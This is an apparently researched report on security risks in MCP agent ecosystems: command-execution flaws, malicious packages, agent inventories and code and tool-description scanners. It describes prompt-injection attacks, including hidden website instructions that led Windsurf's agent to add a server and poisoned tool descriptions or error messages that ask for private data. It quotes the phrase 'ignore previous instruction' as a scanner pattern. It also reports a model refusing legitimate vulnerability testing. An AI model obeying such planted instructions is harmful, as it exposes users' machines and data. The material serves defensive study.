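The vendor OX Security published a report on 15 April 2026 that called this a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are the company's own and are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over, because downloads include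 repeated and harmless installations, and a public server is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence a command that it runs.

The demonstrations are stronger evidence. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, and its case studies show several ways in:

- LangFlow, an open-source tool that IBM owns, let people configure MCP servers through a web page. Any visitor could obtain the session token needed to do so, and could therefore run commands on the machine without an account.
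- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its page, but the software behind the page also accepted local ones. The researchers logged in, altered a request on its way to the platform and ran a command on its production servers.
- Flowise had anticipated the risk and allowed only certain programs. One of those programs could itself start others, which defeated the restriction.
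- Windsurf, a coding application, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. A malicious website gave the agent hidden instructions to add an entry, and Windsurf then ran the command in it. This attack did require deceiving a model, and the user had to copy a prompt from the site, although OX describes it as "zero-click".

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the company did not accept the finding as a vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio adapters and to state that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project's policy similarly states that a client and the local server it starts may run with equivalent privileges, and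 it lists attacks between them among the intended behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities.

That position is reasonable for a program on the user's own machine. The function's purpose is to start programs, and someone who can already edit the user's settings can usually run commands in other ways. Smimite, who audited his own company's MCP server after reading the report, also considers the technical finding narrower than its headline, since it concerns clients that let untrusted people fill in the start command.

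Anthropic's point about permission does not fit LangFlow or Letta, where the attacker supplied the configuration over the web and nobody on the receiving side had a change to approve. It does not fit Windsurf well either, since OX reports that the application hid the content of the change. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says attacks on them needed some action by the user.

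OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands from a predefined list, or at least require developers to turn on a setting whose name marks it as unsafe. It claims that one such change would protect every project built on the SDKs. Its own Flowise test casts doubt on that, because a list of permitted programs fails if one of them can start another. A list of complete commands, including arguments, would work better, but users could then add a new local server only after a developer had approved it. The unsafe setting's name would not stop an attack by itself, but it would warn developers like those at LangFlow before they connected a web form to the setting.

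"Systemic" fairly describes a mistake that many separate teams made with the same function, but the word is misleading if it suggests that every MCP server is open to attack. The project's own guidance already supports part of OX's case. According to the security firm Cantina, the guidance treats local server setup as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing (restricting the server's access to the rest of the machine).

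### A vulnerable connector: mcp-remote

A company can also be exposed by software someone else wrote. The open-source connector mcp-remote lets clients that support only local servers use remote ones. It runs on the user's machine, where the client treats it as a local server, and forwards messages to the remote server.

On 9 July 2025, JFrog (2025) announced that a malicious remote server could use mcp-remote to run commands on the machine running it. A remote server tells mcp-remote where to find the login page, and the affected versions did not handle that address safely. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (JFrog, 2025) describes how a crafted address led to an operating-system command. The user only had to connect, so careful approval of each tool call would not have prevented the attack.

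The command injection flaw in mcp-remote affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Mitchell (2025), in *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems*, reports that version 0.1.16 fixed it. GCVE's record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists no exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day of the announcement and doesn't cover anything later.

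### A malicious package: postmark-mcp

Two months later, an attacker published a malicious MCP server. Postmark is a service for sending email from software, and its developers had put an MCP server on GitHub. The attacker copied the code and released it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September 2025 and the first harmful version, 1.0.16, to 17 September.

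Koi Security, which found the package, reports that from this version on it copied every email to the developer's own server. A single added line of code put a hidden recipient on each message. Agents that used the package called the right tool with the right arguments, and the intended recipient received the email. The MCP server sent the copy on its own. This did not require a change to the tool's description, so pinning the description would not have helped.

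Koi describes the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The number of emails it stole is much less certain. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) explains that Koi's researcher started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that about 300 organisations actively used the package and sent 10 to 50 emails a day each, which gave his estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The number of organisations is a guess, and if ThaiCERT's dates are right, the package was too new to have a settled weekly download rate.

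The publisher later deleted the package from npm (The Hacker News, 2025). This stopped new installations but left existing copies running, so companies that had installed the package still had to remove it and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

Public directories of MCP servers may not catch such packages. OX Security says it submitted a test entry to 11 of them and nine accepted it.

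### What the July 2026 revision leaves to developers

The July 2026 revision removed some weaknesses. Under earlier revisions, an attacker who obtained a session identifier could impersonate its user if the server accepted the identifier as proof of identity. If several copies of a server shared a message queue, the attacker could also send an event to one copy under the stolen identifier, and another copy would deliver it to the victim's client. Both attacks remain possible on servers that still use sessions. Zavodchik and colleagues say the revision also made authentication stricter and stopped servers from sending unexpected prompts.

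The handles that replace sessions bring a new risk because they are part of the conversation. A handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` can end up in a shared transcript or a support ticket. Pik (2026), who works for the security vendor Backslash, warns in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that someone who finds the handle there could use it if the server accepts it from any caller.

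A well-designed server stores the handle's owner when it creates the handle. On each later call, it takes the user's identity from the access token, compares it with the owner and refuses the call if they differ. It also makes handles too long and random to guess, and lets them expire. The ownership check stops a stranger from using the employee's handle. It does not help when an injection leads her own assistant to misuse the handle, because the assistant is acting under her account.

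A server that pauses a task to wait for an answer may give the client an object that records the task's progress, which the client returns with the answer. In a payment, a dishonest client could change the amount or the recipient before returning the object. The server can prevent this by signing the object cryptographically and verifying the signature on return. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the specification tells developers to verify the object's integrity but prescribes no method. Clients can also attach their own metadata to almost any message. If a server accepted, without checking, metadata that described the sender as an administrator, a client could gain administrator rights with a single request.

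Long tasks can now continue after the client disconnects. An attacker could start many resource-intensive tasks with little effort and exhaust the server, so operators need per-user limits.

Pik is also concerned about the deprecation of Roots, a feature through which a client tells a server which folders to work in. Roots still works despite its deprecation, contrary to her claim that it no longer exists. She also writes that it enforced the folder boundary, but it only gives the server a list, and a local server running with the user's permissions can open other files anyway. Only a restriction by the operating system or a sandbox reliably keeps such a server out of other folders.

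Another risk comes from MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server send an interactive panel, such as a form or a dashboard, for the host to display. Suppose the issue tracker offers a panel that lists recent issues. A stranger opens an issue whose text contains a script, and the server inserts that text into the panel without making it harmless. When the employee views the panel, the script runs. Web developers call this stored cross-site scripting, and the usual remedy is to encode outside text so that the browser displays it instead of running it.

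The specification requires hosts to isolate the panel from the rest of the application. A script running in the panel can still read what it shows, send that elsewhere or display a false request for a password. If the script also escaped the isolation, it could reach the user's source code and terminal in a coding application. A malicious server doesn't need a flaw that lets a script into the panel, because it can design its panel to look like the host's login window.

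Both analyses appeared before the final specification, so the attacks they describe on its new features are predictions. Pik recounts an incident in which an agent with a routine reporting task opened 340 other files and sent credentials to an outside address, but that happened under the earlier design. Both companies sell protection, and Pik's claim that network tools cannot see handles supports the case for her employer's product, which runs on users' machines. The claim is true for local servers, but with a remote server the handle is an ordinary argument in an HTTP request, and a gateway that reads the request body can see it.

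## How do teams find the agents and MCP servers they are running?

When researchers reported the flaw in mcp-remote and the email-copying package `postmark-mcp`, companies had to find out whether any staff had installed either one. They could look this up if they had an *inventory*, a maintained record of the agents and servers in use. Otherwise, they had to search their machines or ask everybody. Servers missing from the inventory also go untested, because nobody knows to test them.

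### What an inventory entry holds

According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a company needs a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent, with evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs. A security tester needs more detail. An entry for the office assistant might look like this, with invented values:

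| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of customer support; weekly summaries of customers' issues |
| Model | Hosted model from an outside provider, fixed to its September 2026 release |
| Host | Desktop assistant, version 4.2, on twelve support laptops |
| Servers | Issue tracker (remote), file store (local), email (remote) |
| Tools | List, read and comment on issues; search and read files; send email |
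| Credentials | Each employee's OAuth tokens for the tracker and email; the file store runs under the employee's own account |
| Data reached | Issues that strangers can write; every company file the employee can open, including contracts |
| Versions | File store package 1.8.3; fingerprints of all tool descriptions, taken on 14 September |
| Approval | Required for every email and comment, not for reading |
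| Last test | 21 September 2026, with planted issues; repeat after any change to the rows above |

If someone reports a flaw in the file store's package, the team can check the entry to see which version it runs. The team can also look up which credential to revoke if an attacker steals an email token. Because the entry covers the whole agent, the team can see from the tools and data rows that the assistant meets all three conditions for data theft.

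Software can fill in part of an entry. According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, the company's security product Defender records an agent's name, version, process, device and user, when Defender first detected it, and whether the agent approves its own actions. Defender also records any of the agent's MCP servers that it detects. A person still has to supply the agent's purpose and its owner, who may not be the employee who runs it.

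The team also has to decide what counts as one agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that Defender treats each combination of user, device and type of agent as a separate agent. If Defender recognised the office assistant, it would count the assistant on the twelve laptops as twelve agents, while the table above counts it as one.

### Searching machines, logs and accounts

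| Method | What a team can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files on staff machines | Which servers an application is set up to use, even when nothing is running | Files in places the scanner does not check; agents without such a file |
| Process and package records | Which known products are installed or running | Home-made scripts, which look like any other Python or Node.js program |
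| Network logs | Which machines contact model providers or remote servers | Local servers and local models; often laptops outside the company network |
| Gateway logs | Which tools agents call through the gateway, and when | Agents that connect to a server directly |
| OAuth grants at the identity provider | Which applications employees have allowed into their accounts, and with what permissions | Servers that use API keys or no login; grants held by another company |
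| Agent registries of cloud and office platforms | Agents built on the platform, and any others it supports | Unsupported products and devices that are not enrolled |
| Self-registration | Purpose, owner and type of data | Agents that employees do not report |

Configuration files are a good place to start because many hosts list their MCP servers in a known location. Claude Code uses `.claude.json` in the user's home folder, and Cursor uses `mcp.json` in its own settings folder. Many applications also read a second file inside a project's folder. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their scanner reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers set up for a single project.

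These files often contain keys, so a careless scanner could leak secrets. *Agent and MCP inventory*, from the security vendor GitGuardian, describes a tool that reads the files on the employee's machine and by default sends back only information about the agents and servers. If the tool finds a key, it sends a fingerprint of the key. It also collects the email address of the agent's subscription, which shows whether the employee is using a company or personal account.

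A configuration file shows that someone set up a server, but not that anyone uses it. Network logs can show use, but in little detail. For example, a web proxy may record that a laptop contacted a model provider but not which program did so, which makes an approved assistant look the same as an unapproved script. Network logs also miss messages between a host and a local stdio server, because those messages never reach the network.

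The company's identity provider, the service that manages employees' logins, can list the applications to which employees have granted access. If a service such as an issue tracker uses its own authorization server, the grant may appear only there. Many MCP servers don't use OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found OAuth on 2,428 of 7,973 servers on the public internet, or about 30%. The share using OAuth may be higher among servers that companies choose for their staff.

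Self-registration depends on employees being willing to report what they use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people. Among those who used AI at work, 78% brought their own AI tools and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. The survey asked about AI tools in general, so it does not measure how common unapproved agents are, but it suggests that a registration form alone will miss some agents.

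Canale and Soulis also cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The figure was measured on machines rather than self-reported, but it includes approved servers, and developers are more likely than most employees to use MCP.

The methods work best when a team compares their results. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly reads the activity records of AI systems and looks for each system in the company's registry. If a system is missing, the program creates an entry marked as pending review and prompts an administrator to register it properly. It also logs searches that find nothing, so an auditor can later confirm they took place. The program can only find systems that already send their records somewhere it can read.

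### Agents that leave few traces

A homemade agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer or settings file. Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by such a script with those left by Claude Code on the same Windows computer. Claude Code left an identifiable process, a connection to its provider, an editor extension, an installed package, settings folders and a usage history. The script left a connection to the provider and a command shell it had started.

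Ordinary software does both of these things too. When a developer installs a package with npm, npm downloads it over an encrypted connection and may run its installation script in a shell. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twins" for two programs whose behaviour differs only in the service they contact. A detector that ignores which service a program contacts must either flag both twins or miss both.

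Their open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore first compares each program's connections with a list of 184 entries for AI services, then checks whether a program that contacts a listed service has also started a shell. The researchers ran a test five times on one computer, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of its runs. The researchers built both the agents and the detector, and they say the test is too small to rank detection methods.

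The tool's main weakness was timing. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and in those cases the tool has to look up the service's name in a temporary record that Windows keeps for one to five minutes. The tool detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. It also missed agents running inside WSL 2, the Linux environment within Windows. Continuous logging of processes and connections should catch more short-lived agents, but Canale and Soulis did not test it.

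A company also has to decide what happens after a detection. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and doesn't block the agent. Microsoft's deployment guidance, which Canale and Soulis quote, describes scans that run without notifying employees. With notices, each false alarm interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong, but notices also give employees a reason to register their agents.

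### Agent registries and identities

Large platforms now maintain part of the inventory themselves. Microsoft's *AI agent inventory* describes a Defender page that lists agents built on Microsoft's platforms and supported third-party platforms, with a separate tab for agents on employees' machines. The columns for cloud agents include the number of MCP servers, the tools discovered and active alerts.

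For agents on employees' machines, the registry depends on recognising known products. Microsoft says Defender can identify more than 20 local agents on Windows and macOS, including Cursor, Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop and OpenClaw. According to Microsoft's *Local agent discovery overview*, this works only on devices the employer has enrolled in Defender, so it misses agents on unenrolled personal laptops. Canale and Soulis point out that a list of products also misses home-made scripts.

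Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its agent-management product, Agent 365, would share its inventory of local agents with Defender and with Intune, which manages company devices. It also planned, starting in June, to map each agent's devices, MCP servers and identities, and the cloud resources those identities can reach. Such a map helps teams fill in the "data reached" field, which is hard to do by hand because an employee's account may have gained permissions over many years.

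Even a complete registry may not show who did what. The office assistant uses the employee's tokens, so the tracker's log may show her name whether she wrote a comment or the assistant did. If the assistant had its own identity, the log could show that it had acted on her behalf. The company could also revoke the assistant's access without locking her out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on this problem. In a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose building on existing standards instead of inventing new ones for agents:

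- OAuth and OpenID Connect already handle delegated permissions and logins.
- SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so other systems can verify which program is contacting them.
- SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems. A company could use it to close an agent's accounts when it retires the agent.

The paper asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last for one task or longer, and how to link it to the person who authorised an action. It also asks how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The project would cover agents inside organisations and leave untrusted outside agents for later.

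NIST published the draft on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft, is due to present the next steps on 10 November. The draft lists open questions and candidate standards, so companies can't yet use it as a practical guide.

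### Searching from outside with Petrel

A company can also look for its own servers from the public internet, as outsiders already do. Logs covering 14 days on one small web host with little traffic showed scans for both MCP servers and AI assistant credentials (Santander Pelaez, 2026, *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*).

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, describes an open-source scanner called Petrel that finds public MCP servers in three steps:

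1. Petrel collects possible addresses from eleven sources. These are a public log of website certificates, the code-hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the package libraries npm and PyPI, the MCP directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com, and the internet-scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan.
2. It removes duplicates by putting each address into a standard form and comparing the domain and path.
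3. It sends each address an `initialize` message, the opening of the old MCP handshake. It counts a server as confirmed if the reply is a valid result that gives a protocol version and a list of capabilities. It also tries an older method of connection that some servers still use.

Padilla ran Petrel four times in July 2026. The first run was a calibration pass with fewer sources.

| Date | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers |
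|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four counts add up to 972, but many servers appeared more than once, leaving 640 distinct servers. Padilla then tested 414 of these with a second tool, Corvus.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. The earlier runs suggest even faster turnover. The runs on 15 and 18 July found at most 212 servers between them, and the totals imply that 151 of these did not appear in either later run. Padilla attributes the losses to short-lived installations, such as previews of unfinished software, test systems and developers' laptops that go offline.

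Some of the missing servers may still have been running. A server would have failed the check if it timed out or if its owner had added a login that blocked the `initialize` message. The number of confirmed servers also more than tripled between the second and third runs, although the number of candidates grew by only 13%. The 41.6% is therefore the share of servers that stopped answering Petrel, which may be larger than the share that shut down.

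Servers often disappear, which still makes them hard to inventory. A company that scans its domains every three months could miss a server that was public for a week, and the same vulnerable code could return at a new address. Recording each server's owner and source code along with its address helps the team recognise it when it moves. An outside scan also cannot find local stdio servers or servers that are reachable only from the internal network.

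### Why published totals differ

Published totals range from several hundred MCP servers to more than 20,000, largely because researchers count different things. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses on 28 April 2026. Censys had started looking for MCP only four days earlier, and by 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. Much of this increase probably came from finding servers that already existed. Padilla also reports about 21,000 and at one point attributes the figure to "dedicated registries", but cites a Censys search on 1 May.

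The official MCP registry had a similar total, 21,643 entries in August (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*), but for a different reason. Anyone can publish a server there, and an entry tells clients where to find the server but does not show that it is running. Of the 72,606 version records behind these entries, 73.1% list software packages to install and 35.9% list a remote address. The registry also has 2,548 entries that point to code repositories that no longer resolve. It does not store tool definitions, so a company cannot use it to fill in the tools field of its inventory. An entry's contents can also change while its name stays the same.

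Other totals use narrower or broader definitions. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found about 1,000 public servers, counting only those without authorization controls. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, and 7,973 passed a handshake check. Two researchers reviewed 100 of those and found one that was not an MCP server. The "19,000 MCP servers" in the title of Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* are code repositories.

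| Total | What it counts | Does it include a server that runs only on laptops? |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 (Bitsight, December 2025) | Public servers without authorization | No |
| 7,973 (Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) | Combinations of network address and port that passed a handshake check | No |
| 12,520, then over 21,000 (Censys, April and May 2026) | Public services that answered the company's probe | No |
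| 640 (Padilla, July 2026) | Distinct web addresses confirmed in any of four runs | No |
| 21,643 (Kraishan, August 2026) | Names in the official registry | Yes, if someone registered it |
| More than 19,000 (Trend Micro) | Code repositories | Only its published code |

Even a single study's count can include many near-duplicates. Censys found 177 services at one network address, and 42.6% of all services offered the same set of tools as at least one other. One family of 319 nearly identical services differed mainly in the local area named in each title. Some entries may also be fake. Censys judged that a server that appeared to expose a company's production passwords and keys was probably a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers.

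### Discovery after the handshake

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the `initialize` handshake, which Petrel and the scanner used by Zhou and colleagues rely on. Censys also collected its data during this handshake. A server that supports only the new revision could reject the `initialize` message, and a scanner would then fail to identify it as an MCP server. Zhou and colleagues also searched for the `mcp-session-id` header, which the new revision drops.

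This does not affect the totals above, because every outside scan took place before the revision came out on 28 July. Later scans could miss more servers as developers upgrade, so a lower count might mean only that fewer servers answer the old greeting.

A scanner can adapt by sending the new `server/discover` request or an ordinary request for the server's tools. If neither works, it can try the old handshake. Petrel, as Padilla describes it, would need this additional check. A study comparing counts from before and after July should report how many servers answered each kind of request.

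The old handshake could also distort scanners' version counts, because the scanner and server negotiated which version to use. Censys reports that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 revision and calls it the current one, although two newer revisions were already out. This figure may partly reflect the version that Censys's probe proposed rather than the newest one each server supported.

The new revision makes some discovery easier inside a company. A gateway can list the tools that agents call by reading the request headers. According to Model Context Protocol, each request can also carry the name and version of the client software, which helps a team work out which hosts are in use. But the client supplies this information itself, so an unapproved agent could give the name of an approved one. The access token is better evidence of whose account is being used.

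Kale argues that gateways must now inspect every request, because there is no session start where they could check a client once. Clients can also store a server's tool list for a period the server sets. The lists therefore pass through the gateway less often, so a team whose gateway builds its inventory from them may need to request the lists itself to keep the inventory current.

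## What can be learned from scanning a server's code and tool descriptions?

Once a company knows which MCP servers it runs, a tester can begin with a *static scan*, which examines a server's code, settings and tool descriptions without running the server. A scan that uses pattern matching takes seconds and cannot damage a production database, so a team can repeat it after every change. Researchers can also scan thousands of public servers this way to estimate how common a weakness is.

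An example server from Snyk shows why a tester needs to scan both code and tool descriptions. Its package-search tool has the poisoned description discussed earlier, which a scanner that reads only code would miss. The code behind that tool is sound, because it passes the search term to npm as a separate value. Another tool, which looks up a single package, has a short, accurate description, but its code pastes the package name into an operating-system command. A scanner that reads only descriptions would miss that flaw.

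### Matching patterns

A pattern-matching scanner compares a server's files with a list of suspicious forms. For the package lookup, it might work like this:

1. The scanner collects the source files and leaves out tests and demonstrations.
2. It searches for a function that runs an operating-system command with a variable inserted into the command's text.
3. It discards matches that fit an exception, such as those inside a comment.
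4. It reports the file and line of each remaining match.

The scanner can't determine where the variable's value comes from. If the developer set it to a fixed value elsewhere in the program, no attacker can change it, and the report is a false alarm.

A scanner can search tool descriptions in the same way. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) searched for every combination of synonyms for the three words in "ignore previous instruction". It also searched for labels that attract a model's attention, such as a tag marked "important". An attacker can evade both searches by presenting the instruction as a routine technical requirement, and the searches can also flag an honest developer's warning to the model not to obey instructions in outside text.

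### Tracing input to a dangerous operation

In *taint analysis*, the scanner marks a value as tainted if an outsider could supply it, follows it through the program, and reports it if it reaches a dangerous operation without passing a suitable check.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, describe a scanner that does this for servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript:

1. It treats the parameters of every tool as tainted.
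2. It uses a list of 367 functions that run commands, fetch web addresses or work with files.
3. With CodeQL, a program for querying source code, it looks for paths from a parameter to one of these functions.
4. It drops any path with a recognised safeguard, such as a check that a file lies inside the permitted folder.
5. It then works out which MCP tool each remaining path belongs to, because the initial alert names only a file, which may define many tools.

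One path led to a serious flaw in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop. Its file-writing tool inserts the destination path into a command that runs with administrator rights, and the tool's description gives no indication of this.

A path in the code may still be impossible to exploit, so VIPER-MCP adds a live test. It starts the server in isolation and places monitors on the dangerous functions. A model writes ordinary-looking requests, and an agent carries them out. The monitors record how far a test value travelled, and the model uses this to revise the request.

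The agent often made flaws harder to confirm. In one case it kept replacing unusual characters in an argument with harmless ones, so VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to confirm the flaw. This gives a server some accidental protection, but an attacker who can send messages directly to the server avoids it.

Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories with VIPER-MCP and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with a visible effect on the running server. By publication, 67 had received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The true number is probably higher, because VIPER-MCP covers only command injection, server-side request forgery (SSRF) and path traversal, and it can't test servers that need an outside service to start. In a sample of 500 servers, the code analysis took 83 seconds on average and the whole process about 15 minutes.

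Sun and colleagues also measured accuracy on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had found free of such flaws. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. That miss rate makes the tool look better than it should, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. It missed kinds of flaw that it doesn't yet cover, such as SQL injection.

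The results of the live stage depend heavily on the model used. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 servers, because the model refused to help with what looked like an attack.

### Reading and judging tool descriptions

Invariant Labs, which demonstrated tool poisoning, wrote a scanner for it called mcp-scan. Snyk now maintains it as agent-scan, according to AppSec Santa. The scanner finds the configuration files of applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, examines the servers listed there and flags tool descriptions that contain injected instructions. It also pins tool definitions to detect rug pulls, as OffSecML notes.

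mcp-scan is not a purely static scanner. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, explain that it obtains descriptions from the server instead of analysing the source code. They had to install each server and supply the credentials it needed. A local server has to start before it can list its tools, so its start-up code runs before the scan can give a result. A tester who suspects a package should therefore scan it inside a sandbox.

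While setting up the servers, Hasan and colleagues noticed problems that mcp-scan did not flag. A server for Apple Notes required access to the whole disk, and a server for the game engine Godot came with automatic approval for sensitive operations.

A scanner can also ask a language model to judge the descriptions:

1. The scanner collects the tool names, descriptions and other information about the server.
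2. It gives them to a model with criteria for what counts as suspicious.
3. The model returns a verdict, usually with a reason.
4. A person reviews the tools the model has flagged.

A model used as a judge can recognise an instruction that contains none of the words on a keyword list. But the judge also reads the attacker's text, so a tool description could include an instruction aimed at the judge.

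Cisco's MCP Scanner has an option of this kind, and Sun and colleagues ran it on their 260 servers with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It flagged 32 of the 130 clean servers, often because a tool had powerful but legitimate functions, and missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable ones. The vulnerable servers had flaws in their code, which the judge never saw, so the misses are a poor measure of how well a model detects poisoned descriptions. They show that a clean verdict on the descriptions is no evidence that the code is safe.

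Hostile text can also arrive in a tool's results, where a scanner that reads only descriptions cannot find it. Li and Gao wrote malicious tools that failed on purpose and returned error messages asking for private data. Across four hosts and three models, these messages generally succeeded more often than poisoned descriptions.

### A census of the official registry

Kraishan used pattern matching to estimate how often weaknesses occur in the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of these servers, 17,190 declared a usable GitHub repository. Kraishan downloaded up to 40 files from each repository and obtained code for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry. The scan did not cover the remaining servers, so they cannot be counted as free of weaknesses.

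The scanner used 31 patterns, grouped into eight classes of weakness. It produced 4,719 findings on 2,183 servers, or 15.2% of those scanned.

Kraishan labelled 414 items by hand to measure the scanner's *precision*, the share of its findings that are real. These were 294 findings, 42 from each class that had any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing.

| Class | What the scanner looks for | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
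|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | Settings that open the server to callers without a login | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside software with no fixed or verified version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated fetch (SSRF) | Web requests to unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Outside text inserted into commands or code | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
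| Ambient authority | Permissions broader than the task needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | Badly handled passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's token sent on to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions in tool definitions | 0.00% | Not measurable | None |

The corrected share comes from a short formula:

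corrected share = (flagged servers ÷ scanned servers) × precision

The scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection. Kraishan checked 42 of the findings and only 7 were real, a precision of 0.17. Multiplying the flagged rate by this precision gives an estimated true rate of about 0.18%, or roughly 25 servers. Because only 42 findings were checked, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.09% to 0.32%.

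Precision was higher when pattern matching alone was enough to identify the flaw. A missing version number is visible on one line, so 39 of 42 such findings were real. Pattern matching cannot confirm command injection, because that depends on where a value comes from and whether the code checks it.

The formula corrects for false alarms but not for weaknesses the scanner missed. Only 2 of the 120 unflagged files sampled contained a real problem, a miss rate Kraishan calls small, but the scanner read 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 unflagged files contain a real problem, nearly as many as the scanner's total findings. Because the sample is so small, the number could be anywhere from about 1,200 to 14,000. The corrected shares are therefore lower bounds, and the true figures may be much higher, especially for token passthrough, the class to which both missed problems belonged.

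Kraishan was also the only labeller, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have disagreed. Kraishan counted doubtful cases as false alarms, which lowers the corrected shares further.

Unauthenticated exposure is by far the most common finding, even after correction. Most of these findings come from three settings: accepting connections on every network interface, letting scripts on any website read the server's replies, and switching authentication off. Kraishan attributes them to server templates and frameworks that make these settings the easiest choice, and recommends that frameworks accept only local connections by default. The code shows how a server is set to start, but not whether a firewall or gateway protects it once it runs.

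The three other classes that Kraishan rates as high severity are command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning. The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for at least one high-severity weakness, or about 7.6% after correction. The observed rate was 44.2% among servers that declared SSE, a connection method that MCP has deprecated, so a team with many servers to check could start with those.

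### Why the search found no tool poisoning

The census found no tool poisoning, but the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If only those repositories count, zero findings imply a true rate below about 0.09%, compared with about 0.03% if all 14,353 servers count.

Even that limit covers only poisoning that the four patterns would recognise in public code. An attacker can disguise the wording, or have a remote server send different descriptions from those in its repository. The census also cannot rule out poisoning on servers whose code is private, including most of the suspicious servers in Ox Security's study.

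Other pattern searches had similar results. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations or teaching examples. Five were ordinary servers whose descriptions included instructions for the model to use another tool, for instance to mark an email as handled after reading it. NorthEcho scanned 1,139 servers and flagged seven for injected text in descriptions or parameters, but manual checks did not confirm any tool poisoning.

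By contrast, Hasan and colleagues report potential tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. They drew a random sample of 83 servers and were able to scan 73 with mcp-scan, which flagged four. With a sample this small, the true share that mcp-scan would flag could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Some flagged descriptions may also have been forceful but harmless, like the one about marking emails. The 5.5% is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is common. Together, the studies suggest that openly malicious descriptions are rare in published code. The rate among servers with private code remains unknown.

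### Changes that the registry does not announce

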